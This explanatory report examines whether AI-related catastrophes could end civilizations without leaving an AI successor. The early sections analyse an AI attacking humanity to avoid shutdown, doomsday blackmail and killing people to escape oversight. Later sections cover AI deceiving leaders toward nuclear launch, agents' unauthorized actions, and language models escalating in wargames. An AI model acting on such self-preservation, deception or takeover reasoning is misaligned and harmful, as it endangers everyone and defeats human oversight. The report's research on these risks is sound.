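Waiting is risky for an AI that somebody may switch off in the meantime. If an AI needs ten years to become self-sufficient and expects a constant shutdown hazard rate of 20% per year, its chance of lasting that long is exp(−2), or about 14%. If it thinks it would have a 20% chance of surviving an attack launched today, attacking today gives it a better chance of survival than waiting.

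But if that estimate is accurate, one in five such attacks leaves a surviving AI, which is far too many to fit with our seeing no signs of alien AI. Early attacks could explain the lack of signs only if the attackers nearly always overestimated their chances or did not care about surviving.

The more an AI prepares to survive without people, the more reason it has to fear being shut down. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Turchin argued that people would see an AI building many ordinary robots and attack before it finished. Until then, the AI would depend on a few data centres, which people could bomb, sabotage or cut off from power. The tests an AI would need to run before it could safely kill everyone could therefore get it destroyed.

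Rivals add to the pressure on a young AI that is not yet superintelligent. Turchin and Denkenberger guessed that about a hundred teams were trying to build general AI and would succeed at evenly spaced times over two years. The successes would then be about seven days apart, too short a gap for the first AI to build a decisive lead. The gap might shrink to hours, because the first launch would provoke other teams to release systems that were not ready.

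An AI in this position has little time to find an elegant plan, so Turchin and Denkenberger expected it to choose "simpler and more brutal routes", such as provoking a nuclear war or making a fairly simple bioweapon. Killing everyone would remove the people who could switch it off and the teams building its competitors. Its final goals would make little difference at this stage. An AI that wanted paperclips and one that wanted human happiness would both need to survive the next few weeks, although the second might look for a less harmful way.

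The seven-day gap rests on a guess about the number of teams and a simplifying assumption about their timing, so it only illustrates how close a race could be. Turchin and Denkenberger also gave a reason to expect an AI to wait before attacking. An AI that cooperates with its owners does not have to spend resources on hiding or fighting, and it can acquire a large infrastructure with their help. They thought an AI capable of building its own nanomachines could probably take over without killing anybody. The AIs most likely to attack early are therefore those with no better option, which would also be the least likely to survive the result.

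Blackmail could also lead to a catastrophe that no AI survives. A young AI might build a doomsday weapon and threaten to use it unless people handed over control. If it valued control highly enough, it could consider the threat worthwhile even with a 99% chance of human extinction. Those odds would be very dangerous for its makers, but about one in a hundred such AIs would still succeed, so blackmail would not filter out all of them.

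An AI might also misjudge what it can do. One commenter on the AI Impacts post asked how much harm the weakest possible system could cause, and compared the result to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. His example was a successor to ChaosGPT, a 2023 experiment in which someone told an AI agent to destroy humanity. The imagined successor acts out the role of an evil AI without thinking through the consequences, and seizes enough computers, communications and power to bring society down. It later needs maintenance, but nobody is left to provide it.

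OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had taken unauthorized actions, long before any AI could keep itself running. Such agents can act against their makers' wishes without a plan for surviving alone. Still, a catastrophe seems unlikely to come from an AI that doesn't know it needs people at all, because any AI that understood a power grid well enough to destroy it would probably know what the grid was for. Overconfidence is a more plausible cause. An AI may know that it needs technicians but wrongly believe that its robots can do their work.

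Some AIs may not care whether they survive. AI Impacts noted that some people kill others and then themselves, so an intelligent being can choose to do both. An AI without long-term goals would have no strong reason to preserve itself, but it would also have less reason to take over the world.

This difficulty disappears when people supply the motive. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch, 2025) sorts events that kill all or almost all humans by who intended them: nobody, a state, an institution, an individual or the AI. If a person or an organisation wants everyone dead, an obedient AI can help without having any view on its own future. The hazard rate then depends on how many people want to kill everyone and how easily AI lets them do it.

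### Collapse that nobody intends

An economy that depends on AI could also fail by accident. Turchin and Denkenberger expected power generation, transport and food production to lose their ability to work without computers as they became more computerised, until switching the computers off would leave people without food, heating or medicine. Nuclear plants and dams would become dangerous without intensive maintenance. They compared civilization to an animal, in which a very small injury can kill every cell, whereas a colony of separate cells would lose only a few.

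AI could make a collapse more likely if everyone relied on the same systems. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model on which many other products run. *Expert Assessment* (2025) warned that entire sectors could come to depend on a few similar foundation models, so that one fault would disrupt them all. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise noted that shared models can turn isolated failures into correlated ones. Correlated failures are harder to recover from because a country normally recovers with help from places that did not fail.

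Finance already shows a mild form of this dependence. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which about three quarters of British financial firms were using AI. Shelby points out that a firm's AI can be accurate, fair and well documented even if the firm has no rehearsed way to keep operating when the supplier fails. The failure may also be hard to notice. A model that assesses loans can keep answering every application promptly while its answers get steadily worse, and monitoring that checks only for outages will not detect the decline.

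When AI fails, people can step in only if they still know how. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes operators who become passive supervisors and lose the awareness they need to spot a fault and take over. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) raises a similar concern about whole societies. Each task people hand to AI makes the next one slightly harder to do without it, and going back may eventually become practically impossible, even if everyone can see the danger.

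*Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), gives the fullest account of how such weaknesses could add up. It contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligence causes one abrupt disaster, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The accumulative process has four stages: AI causes local disturbances, these spread through connected systems, the systems amplify one another's errors, and at some threshold the whole network changes abruptly.

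Her main example is set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into rival American and Chinese blocs. Fake evidence is so common that people no longer trust official information. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, riots follow, and years of disinformation make it hard to organise a response. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail in the unfamiliar conditions, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The scenario does not involve a superintelligence or any AI that has the goal of killing people.

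If Kasirzadeh is right, the danger rises as society weakens, so a constant hazard rate is the wrong model. The formula still works if the total hazard over the period replaces *hT*. A rate that starts at 0.1% a year and doubles every four years gives a 16% chance of catastrophe within 20 years, compared with 2% if it stays constant. If it doubles every two years, the chance is about 95%. An accumulating danger can therefore look negligible for most of the period and still end most civilizations, though even 95% is well below 99.9%.

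Kasirzadeh considered the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without causing extinction or permanent ruin. She replied that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier one, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This supports the claim that a collapse could be global, but it does little to show that the collapse would be permanent, since the world economy recovered from the pandemic within a few years.

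Sienicki and Sienicki insisted that evidence that a failure can start is not evidence that it will spread, and that neither shows that nobody could recover. People live in many different places and circumstances, and some could adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. A farming community that never used AI would lose much less than a city whose food deliveries depended on it. It is therefore hard for an accidental collapse to meet the requirement that no technological civilization ever returns.

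A catastrophe before AI is self-sufficient could much more easily leave no AI successor. Lee's example of a job that is 99% automated but still needs a person applies to a whole economy. People might have forgotten how to do the 99%, while the machines still could not do the remaining 1%. A disaster that separated them would then leave neither able to run the economy. Companies would constantly be trying to automate the last 1%, however, and this danger would end once they succeeded, because the machines would no longer depend on people.

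### Would the machines stop when the last person died?

*Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) proposes a much slower ending, with falling birth rates as the Great Filter. AI is not the cause, so the scenario is not strictly the kind of catastrophe this report covers. But the argument also requires the machines to stop, and Dougan's claim that they would is relevant to every catastrophe in which people die and working machines remain.

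Dougan starts from the fertility rate, the average number of children per woman. The world's rate fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, and a population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself. Dougan fitted a curve to past data and extended it until the rate levelled off at about 1.35 in the 2200s. On that projection, the population peaks at 10.3 billion in 2084, falls to ten million around 2550 and reaches ten thousand, his threshold for extinction, around the year 3000. If fertility fell to 0.6, the population would reach that threshold in 2434. He argued that intelligent species elsewhere would also invent medicine and contraception, grow comfortable and have fewer children.

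The projection relies on only sixty years of data, yet it assumes that no group anywhere will keep having enough children over the next thousand years. A small community that did so would eventually make up most of the population, as long as later generations did the same. Dougan answered that no advanced economy has ever reversed a fall in fertility and that payments to parents have failed in China. That is a fair reason to expect decline this century, but not to expect every community and every species to behave the same way until extinction.

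He recognised that machines would take over more work as the population shrank, and he asked why they do not colonize the galaxy. He answered that machines will never become conscious. They will remain tools, and when the last human dies they will "cease to operate" because nobody will need them.

Dougan argues that machines will not become conscious because nobody sees them colonizing the universe. This is circular, because he explains the absence of visible machines by saying that machines do not outlast their makers, and then uses that absence as evidence that they don't. We would also see no machines if life almost never began and none were ever built.

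Self-sufficiency also doesn't seem to require consciousness. A bacterium takes in energy, repairs itself and makes copies, and few people think it has to be conscious to do so. Turchin and Denkenberger allowed for an automated economy that continues without people or a purpose, an idea they took from the blogger Scott Alexander. A robot mine could sell metal to a robot factory, and the factory could sell robots to the mine. Each would follow its instructions to keep producing and trading, whether or not it was conscious.

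To keep running after their users are gone, machines need a goal or standing instruction that still applies, since a tool that works only on request would stop. A shrinking, ageing population would have good reason to build machines that maintained power stations and replaced one another without being asked. Under Dougan's main projection, it would have centuries to do so, far longer than even Lee's median estimate for self-sufficient AI. Of the ways a civilization could end, slow decline is therefore one of the least likely to leave no successor. Sudden extinction before AI is self-sufficient would be much more likely to leave none, because the machines would stop for lack of parts and electricity, whether or not they were conscious.

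### Autonomous industry as the deadline

Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, placed the deadline for the Great Filter at autonomous industry in space. In this June paper, a civilization crosses the threshold when AI can maintain and extend its industry beyond the home planet with little help from living beings. Six capabilities are necessary:

- AI that can plan and manage long projects without constant supervision
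- robots that can build, scavenge and make limited repairs
- the use of local materials such as ice and metal
- the manufacture of at least some critical parts away from the home planet
- computers that run for centuries on local energy
- probes with a reasonable chance of reaching nearby stars

Consciousness is not among them. Nor is perfect self-reproduction, since Ivliev thought that partial copying, stored spares and local repair would be enough.

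He argued that after this point, sending something to the stars takes so few resources that at least some civilizations would do it. A ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre of solar collectors near Earth's orbit could gather within a day. Launching one probe a year for ten thousand years would cover roughly ten thousand star systems within a hundred light-years. If each successful probe built two or three more from local materials, there could be millions or billions of outposts within a few million years. A probe could cross the galaxy in about ten million years, roughly a thousandth of the galaxy's age.

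Even a cautious AI might think it worthwhile to keep a few distant archives, since a civilization confined to one star system can lose everything in a single disaster and the archives would take very few resources compared with that loss. Garrett had proposed that AI destroys civilizations before they settle several planets. Ivliev accepted that this may happen, but he thought the lack of signs of other civilizations became truly hard to explain only after industry could extend itself in space.

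Ivliev expected such expansion to be quiet, with small machines that used little power and rarely sent signals. This partly weakens the visibility objection, because telescopes that look for enormous engineering projects could miss such machines. It also makes the absence of artefacts in the solar system more important than the absence of bright signals from distant galaxies. But Ivliev considered searches for such artefacts underdeveloped, so the failure to find any is still weak evidence. He preferred the explanation that no old civilization close enough to reach us ever crossed the threshold, which would not require all of them to hide or show restraint. That could be because AI destroyed them first, or because intelligent life is rare.

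Ivliev's rough guess was that humanity is 50 to 200 years from the threshold. The window for a no-successor catastrophe should close sooner, when machines can sustain themselves on Earth, because a machine population that can survive indefinitely has plenty of time to learn spaceflight, so 200 years is a generous upper limit. Over that period, a hazard rate of 3.5% a year would end 99.9% of civilizations. This rate is much less extreme than 35%, but it would have to persist for two centuries in almost every civilization, without anyone learning to reduce it.

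## Nuclear war that AI starts or escalates

People have been able to start a nuclear war without AI since the middle of the twentieth century, so AI matters here only if it makes such a war more likely or more destructive. It would not have to be very capable to do either. A large nuclear war would destroy machines as well as people, so it could leave no AI successor even at a time when one would survive a plague or an economic collapse. However, many people would probably survive the war.

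### How AI could lead to a launch

The simplest path is a false warning. In September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that a real attack would begin with only five and reported a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. AI might make fewer such mistakes, but there are no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train it on, and an officer may find it harder to see why it has raised an alarm.

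An AI could also deceive people on purpose. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report from the American think tank RAND, considers this possibility. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the report distinguishes "soft" disinformation, such as messages that convince leaders a nuclear strike is necessary, from "hard" disinformation, such as manipulated sensor data. The report also describes two other ways AI could bring about a launch. A government might deliberately give AI a part in nuclear decisions, or an AI might take control without permission, most likely through computer networks at some future time when safeguards are weak.

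Time pressure makes these risks worse. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine takes less, so a leader may have only minutes to decide. Faster analysis by AI could give the leader more time to think, or less if each side expected the other to plan and strike at machine speed. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites James Johnson's argument that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signalling that keeps a crisis stable.

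Governments may have a reason to give automated systems some control. Experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz, which Payne also cites, suggests that a nuclear threat may be more credible when an automated system backs it, because people have less opportunity to back down. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, Perimeter, to pass on launch orders if an attack killed its leaders.

AI might also start a war without having a role in warning or launch. *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* outlines six ways in which AI in, around or directed against nuclear weapons and their command systems could make escalation more likely. Deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI let one country track its rival's submarines and mobile launchers well enough to destroy them all, the rival would lose that ability. A rival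 that expected this could put its missiles on higher alert, let junior commanders launch them, or attack before it happened.

It could also attack the AI project itself. "Mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, is the idea that great powers would sabotage a rival's AI project before it gained a decisive lead. They might begin with spying and covert interference, go on to cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and bomb the building if those failed. MAIM resembles mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. Its supporters hope that the threat of sabotage would deter every state from seeking such a lead, so that nobody had to carry it out.

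One weakness of the comparison is that a nuclear attack is usually unmistakable, whereas progress in AI is hard to see from outside, so a rival may act on a wrong guess about how close a project is to success. A country that buries its data centres or spreads them out makes quiet sabotage less likely to work, which leaves its rivals to choose between accepting defeat and bombing a nuclear power.

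Official commitments focus on keeping people in charge. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France declared that they would maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use them. These were political statements without inspections. They also allow AI to filter the warning data or recommend a response, so a leader with three minutes to approve an AI recommendation would still be formally in control.

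AI is responsible only for the risk it adds. If the risk of a major nuclear war is 0.5% a year without AI and AI doubles it, the chance of such a war within 50 years rises from 22% to 39%. AI would account for less than half of that total risk, and most civilizations facing these odds would still avoid the war.

### Language models in crisis games

Payne, of King's College London, had language models play the leaders of two nuclear powers. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns. The fictional countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, while the other had a larger army and a leader who liked taking risks. The scenarios included a threatened alliance,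 a contest over resources and the fear of a first strike.

On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted their opponent's next move, announced an intention, which did not have to be honest, and chose an action. They moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of these actions but no numbers that ranked them. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15% chance of accidentally escalating one to three steps further up the scale. The opponent saw only the resulting action and could not tell that the escalation was unintended.

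At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, the crisis reached threats of strategic nuclear attack, which would hit the enemy's homeland. The models differed considerably:

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games reaching strategic threats | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
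| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2's figures average games with and without a deadline, in which it behaved very differently. Without a deadline, it reached tactical nuclear use only 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and won 75% of the games. Payne suggested that safety training had made the model reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. He could not test this explanation because he did not know how OpenAI had trained the model.

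The last column of the table represents only three occasions. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, in a game about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but accidents twice escalated its lesser actions to all-out war. In one case, it had ordered several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident turned them into a full nuclear attack.

Eight of the 30 actions involved giving something up, from a minor concession to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. Payne could observe the response to 268 nuclear threats and attacks, and opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of them.

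These results extend those of *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), in which Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate simpler conflicts. Payne also describes a 2024 comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices also depended heavily on the scenario's wording.

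The rules of Payne's game explain some of the escalation. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and it won if its lead grew large enough. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. A model could therefore win by threatening or using nuclear weapons, and nobody suffered the consequences. Some scenarios also encouraged haste. Models playing a rising power often argued that they had to act before their opportunity passed, but the scenario had told them it might not come again.

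The accident rate was also a design choice, and nobody knows what it would be in a real crisis. If each nuclear-level action has a 5% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one accident in ten such actions is 40%. At 15%, it is 80%. Accidents were therefore bound to be common, and 86% of the games had at least one.

A real command system would put many people between a model's recommendation and a launch. Advisers can object, officers have to authenticate orders, and leaders can telephone one another. All of these people are also afraid of dying. Payne thought that fear might partly explain why nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although he also considered that the world may just have been lucky. He wrote that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, but he expected the models to help select targets, assess the risk of escalation and handle communication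 in a crisis.

For those jobs, the contrast between GPT-5.2's two patterns matters more than the overall rate of nuclear use. A model that is cautious in ordinary tests might recommend escalation when time is short, as it usually is in a nuclear crisis. This result is tentative. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. He also considered 21 games too few for firm statistics on every finding, and newer models have replaced the ones he tested.

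### RAND's study of extinction

A nuclear war that AI helped to start would still have to end civilization for good. The RAND researchers set a stricter test. They asked whether AI could kill every human being, leaving aside whether it would want to, and did not count a collapse of society that left survivors. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to prove themselves wrong.

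Nuclear war did not refute the hypothesis. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads in total, but Vermeer's team thought that even an AI that could launch them all would most likely leave survivors. There are too few warheads to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all usable farmland. Even fires in the places with the most fuel would put less ash into the air than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

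Pandemics were a more serious threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thought a few thousand might eventually restore the species. But a combination of engineered diseases could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not tell whether this was likely to cause extinction, but could not rule it out.

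**Geoengineering**, the deliberate alteration of the climate, came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, even if only at the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic made in a year, could make all of Earth uninhabitable for humans. The researchers called this a true extinction threat but were unsure what AI would contribute to it.

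They also considered combinations of disasters. A disease would not have to kill more than 99% of people if somebody also fired nuclear weapons at the remaining population centres. The few who survived a first disaster would also be more vulnerable to a natural disaster that followed.

Vermeer concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to hide its actions and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. It would need to keep running because killing the remaining survivors would take further action after society had begun to collapse. According to The Sociable, the report warned that the infrastructure AI currently depends on would "almost certainly shut down" once a pandemic had killed enough people.

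This makes it harder for AI-caused extinction to explain why we see no alien civilizations. An AI that could hunt down isolated villages for years after the last power engineer had died would have working robots and its own electricity. It would probably also have enough time to start rebuilding its industry, so killing everyone this way would usually leave an AI successor.

The same problem affects the main reply to RAND. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI that had taken control would not need to hurry, because it could have billions of years to carry out its plan. If a nuclear winter failed to kill everyone, the AI could try again. That is a good reason to worry about human extinction, but an AI that can keep trying for even a few thousand years is a successor.

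Geoengineering may be an exception. If an AI released enough of these gases before society collapsed, they would keep heating the planet for centuries after the AI had stopped working. The Sociable's summary lists three minimum requirements for this scenario: organising chemical production on a huge scale, hiding it, and wanting everyone dead. It doesn't list outlasting the human maintainers. The scenario could therefore kill everyone and leave no AI, but the AI would have to be patient enough to run a vast secret industry and not care about its own survival. A person or group with the same aim, helped by an obedient AI, could meet those conditions more easily.

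Vermeer stressed that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident. A nuclear war caused by a false alarm or bad advice would therefore almost certainly leave people alive.

### Famine after a nuclear war

Most of the deaths might come from hunger, mostly among people far from the fighting. If enough soot from burning cities rose into the upper atmosphere, where rain could not wash it out, it would spread around the world and block sunlight for years. Temperatures would fall, and harvests would fail even in countries that had taken no part in the war.

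Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine*, estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. They combined climate simulations with models of major crops and wild fish, and estimated the effect on livestock. They compared six hypothetical wars that would put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. Measures such as wasting less food made only a limited difference.

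The result depends heavily on the model's inputs. Scientists disagree about how much soot a burning city would send high enough to stay in the atmosphere for long. According to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, the 2022 estimate also assumed that international food trade would stop, which would be disastrous for countries that import much of their food. If some trade survived, fewer people might starve. But according to the same paper, industry would collapse in the countries that were hit, leaving farmers elsewhere with less fertilizer and pesticide and reducing harvests more than the cold alone would.

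Even the higher estimate falls far short of extinction. In a world of about eight billion people, five billion deaths would leave roughly three billion survivors. All but one in a million of them would also have to die to reduce the population to 3,000, about the number that Vermeer thought could revive the species. Countries such as Australia and New Zealand grow more food than they eat and are far from most of the likely targets, so tens of millions of people there could survive a war that killed most of humanity.

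### What a war would do to AI hardware

After a plague, a capable AI might have decades to rebuild before its chips stopped working. A nuclear war could destroy the equipment before the AI had time to rebuild.

Electricity would probably fail first. Power stations, ports and large cities are likely targets, and the grid can fail even in places that aren't bombed. A warhead that explodes hundreds of kilometres up produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that induces strong currents in long cables and can damage equipment connected to them. In 1962, an American test about 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. Data centres beyond the range of any explosion could lose power, cooling and communications at once. Spare chips stored in metal cabinets would be much more likely to survive.

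Chip production is even more vulnerable. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that the most advanced factories use. A war between the United States and China could easily destroy the Taiwanese factories. Even if they survived a different war, they would lose suppliers and customers in the countries that were hit.

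A war that destroyed 99% of ten million accelerators would eliminate as many chips as about 90 years of ordinary wear at a loss of 5% a year. The chips that survived the war would still have most of their working lives ahead, but they would be useless if the war had also destroyed the robots and solar panels that an AI needed.

The number of places with everything an AI needs to restart therefore matters more than the number of chips. If there are *m* such places and the war destroys each one independently with probability *p*, the chance that it destroys all of them is *p*^*m*. If *p* is 99%, that chance is 90% for ten places, 37% for a hundred, and about 0.004% for a thousand. The real chance would fall more slowly as *m* grows, because places in the same country would tend to be destroyed or spared together. Even so, a war could prevent an AI from surviving only while such places were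 few or concentrated in the countries under attack.

No such place exists today, so the extra damage from war matters only later, when an AI could recover from a plague but still depends on a few dozen sites with the right equipment. Once capable robots are working on every continent, a war would probably miss some of them. Nuclear war can therefore extend the period in which a catastrophe could leave no AI successor, perhaps by years, but not indefinitely.

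In a war that began with attacks on rival AI projects, as MAIM envisages, the largest data centres would be the first targets. But armed forces build bunkers with their own power supplies so that command systems can keep running after an attack. A military AI in such a bunker might survive even if every commercial data centre were destroyed. It would still need robots and a source of parts, which armed forces have little reason to keep in a command bunker.

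## Engineered pandemics made easier by AI

A small group or even one person might start an engineered pandemic, because a disease spreads on its own once released, whereas only the nine governments with nuclear weapons can start a nuclear war. If AI gave many more people the means to end civilization, its survival would depend on how many people had those means and how often they used them.

### Sotos's model

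Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, reduced this danger to two numbers. *E* is the number of actors (people, groups or states) able to end their civilization. *P* is the chance per year that a given actor does so, on purpose or by accident. Sotos assumed that the actors behave independently and that the first release always ends the civilization.

One actor gets through a year without a release with probability 1 − *P*. All *E* actors get through it with probability (1 − *P*)^*E*, and through *t* years with probability (1 − *P*)^(*Et*). When *P* is very small, ln(1 − *P*) is almost exactly −*P*, so the share of civilizations that survive for *t* years is

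*S*(*t*) = exp(−*EPt*)

This is the earlier hazard-rate formula with *h* equal to *EP*. Half of all civilizations have ended when *EPt* reaches ln 2, so the median lifetime is about 0.7/(*EP*).

In Sotos's main example, a million actors each have a one-in-a-billion chance per year of ending their civilization. Together they give it about a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending each year, so half of all civilizations would be gone in about 700 years, and half of the remainder in the next 700. After 80 halvings, or about 56,000 years, only one civilization in 10^24 would be left. That is a very short time in the history of a galaxy. Sotos put the number of stars in the visible universe at about 10^24, so this would be enough to empty it of civilizations.

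The figure of a million actors is based on a possible future in which some 200,000 hospitals employ people to engineer treatments for individual patients. Sotos also counted the people who published scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and found more than 1.5 million names, about 180,000 of them on five or more articles. Very few of these people could make a weapon, let alone one that ended civilization, but he thought a few innovations could quickly raise *E* to 10,000. For nuclear weapons he put *E* at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia.

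Joshua Cooper's earlier model, which Sotos set out to generalize, shows that a civilization's lifespan depends heavily on whether the first release destroys it. Cooper gave each of ten billion people a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing a disease that killed about half the population. That is a thousand releases in the first year, yet his civilizations lasted 8,000 years on average before the population fell below 4,000. Each release also kills potential attackers, so the danger falls as the population shrinks.

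### How long the danger would have to last

At Sotos's values, time does nearly all the work:

| Years of exposure | Share of civilizations that have ended |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2% |
| 200 | 18% |
| 700 | 50% |
| 6,900 | 99.9% |
| 56,000 | all but one in 10^24 |

If only 2% of civilizations are lost in the first 20 years, the model can explain why we see no others only if civilizations stay vulnerable for millennia. Sotos argued that civilizations would develop advanced biotechnology before they settled other planets, because everyone wants better medicine and interstellar travel is much harder. That order seems plausible, but the gap would have to last thousands of years, and Ivliev roughly guessed that humanity is only 50 to 200 years from industry that can extend itself in space.

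The gap could be shorter if *E* kept growing. Sotos showed that if *E* grows at a rate *r*, a civilization takes ln(1 + *rt*)/*r* years to reach the total exposure it would reach in *t* years if *E* stayed constant. Growth of 2% a year cuts the median lifetime from 700 years to about 135, and the 56,000 years to about 350. After 350 years, however, more than a billion people would be able to end civilization. Over the first 20 years, this growth raises the risk only from 2.0% to about 2.4%.

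At Sotos's value of *P*, one in a billion, some 350 million people would need to have the means from the start for 99.9% of civilizations to fail within 20 years. At a higher *P*, fewer people would be enough. Sotos noted that with a thousand actors and a *P* of one in a thousand, half of all civilizations would end within about eight months, and fewer than one in a billion would last 25 years. He considered a *P* of one in a billion optimistic for people in general, but nobody has a way to measure the true figure.

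The model also holds *E* and *P* constant, which Sotos admitted was unlikely in a real civilization. He defended a long period of danger by imagining a million different attacks that each take a year to counter, so that a new threat always replaces the last. A defence also has to reach everyone in time, somebody has to decide to use it, and some attacks may have no defence. This is a good argument against relying on a separate remedy for each disease, but it is weaker against general measures such as clean indoor air, protective equipment and sealed shelters, which can work against a disease nobody has seen before.

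Even slow progress in defence would greatly reduce the long-run risk. If the yearly risk starts at 0.1% and halves every century, the risks of all future years add up to only about 0.14, so about 13% of civilizations would ever die this way. For 99.9% to die despite the same progress, the risk would have to start at nearly 5% a year.

The assumption that releases are independent is also doubtful. A war, a violent ideology or a much-publicized attack could raise *P* for thousands of people at once, so releases would come in clusters. In the model, one release is enough to end a civilization, so the extra releases in a cluster make no difference. For the same average number of releases, clustering therefore makes a civilization more likely to have none.

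Differences between civilizations are a more serious problem for the model as an explanation for the empty sky. Sotos assumed that *E* and *P* are the same everywhere. If one civilization in a thousand found a way to bring *P* to zero, perhaps through the "pervasive and perfect surveillance" that he mentioned, at least one in a thousand would escape this danger indefinitely, which is far more than one in 10^24. Sotos made a reasonable case that biotechnology is universal, but a filter that strong also requires almost every intelligent species to have members willing or careless enough to cause a catastrophe with it, and no way to stop them.

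### How AI could change the numbers

Few people have both the wish to kill on a huge scale and the skill to do it. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks, as saying that there is so little terrorism because most people don't want to commit it and are busy. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fears that AI will supply the missing skill. He thinks there may be many malicious but otherwise average people, and that if they all had an easy way to kill millions, one would eventually use it. AI could also help existing experts do more harm than they could alone.

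In Sotos's terms, this would mostly raise *E*. It could also raise the average *P*, because becoming a biologist takes years of study around teachers and colleagues, which probably discourages or exposes some dangerous people. Someone who got the same ability from an AI would not have gone through that. Training does not guarantee safety, however. *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the company had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support weapons development.

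AI systems could also be actors, and Sotos allowed *E* to include machines. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an AI agent had started a biological weapons project on its own. The more immediate risk it described was that an agent with a broad research goal, access to outside tools and little supervision might do something dangerous that nobody had asked for. Such an accident would count towards *P*, since Sotos included every cause of a release, intended or not.

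The need for laboratory work still limits what AI can do in biology, but automation is starting to ease that constraint. According to Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist*, OpenAI's GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a target protein by 40%. At least for now, the organisations that own such laboratories can control who uses them.

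Defences can lower both numbers. Because *E* includes only actors whose attack would succeed, a good enough vaccine removes people from it even if their knowledge and intentions stay the same. AI can also help develop these defences. *Researchers Are Using AI to Create Vaccines—and It's Working* (Cara, 2026) describes a vaccine designed with AI at the University of Cambridge to protect against many coronaviruses. In a first human trial, it appeared safe and produced an immune response to several of them. This kind of trial cannot show whether the vaccine prevents disease.

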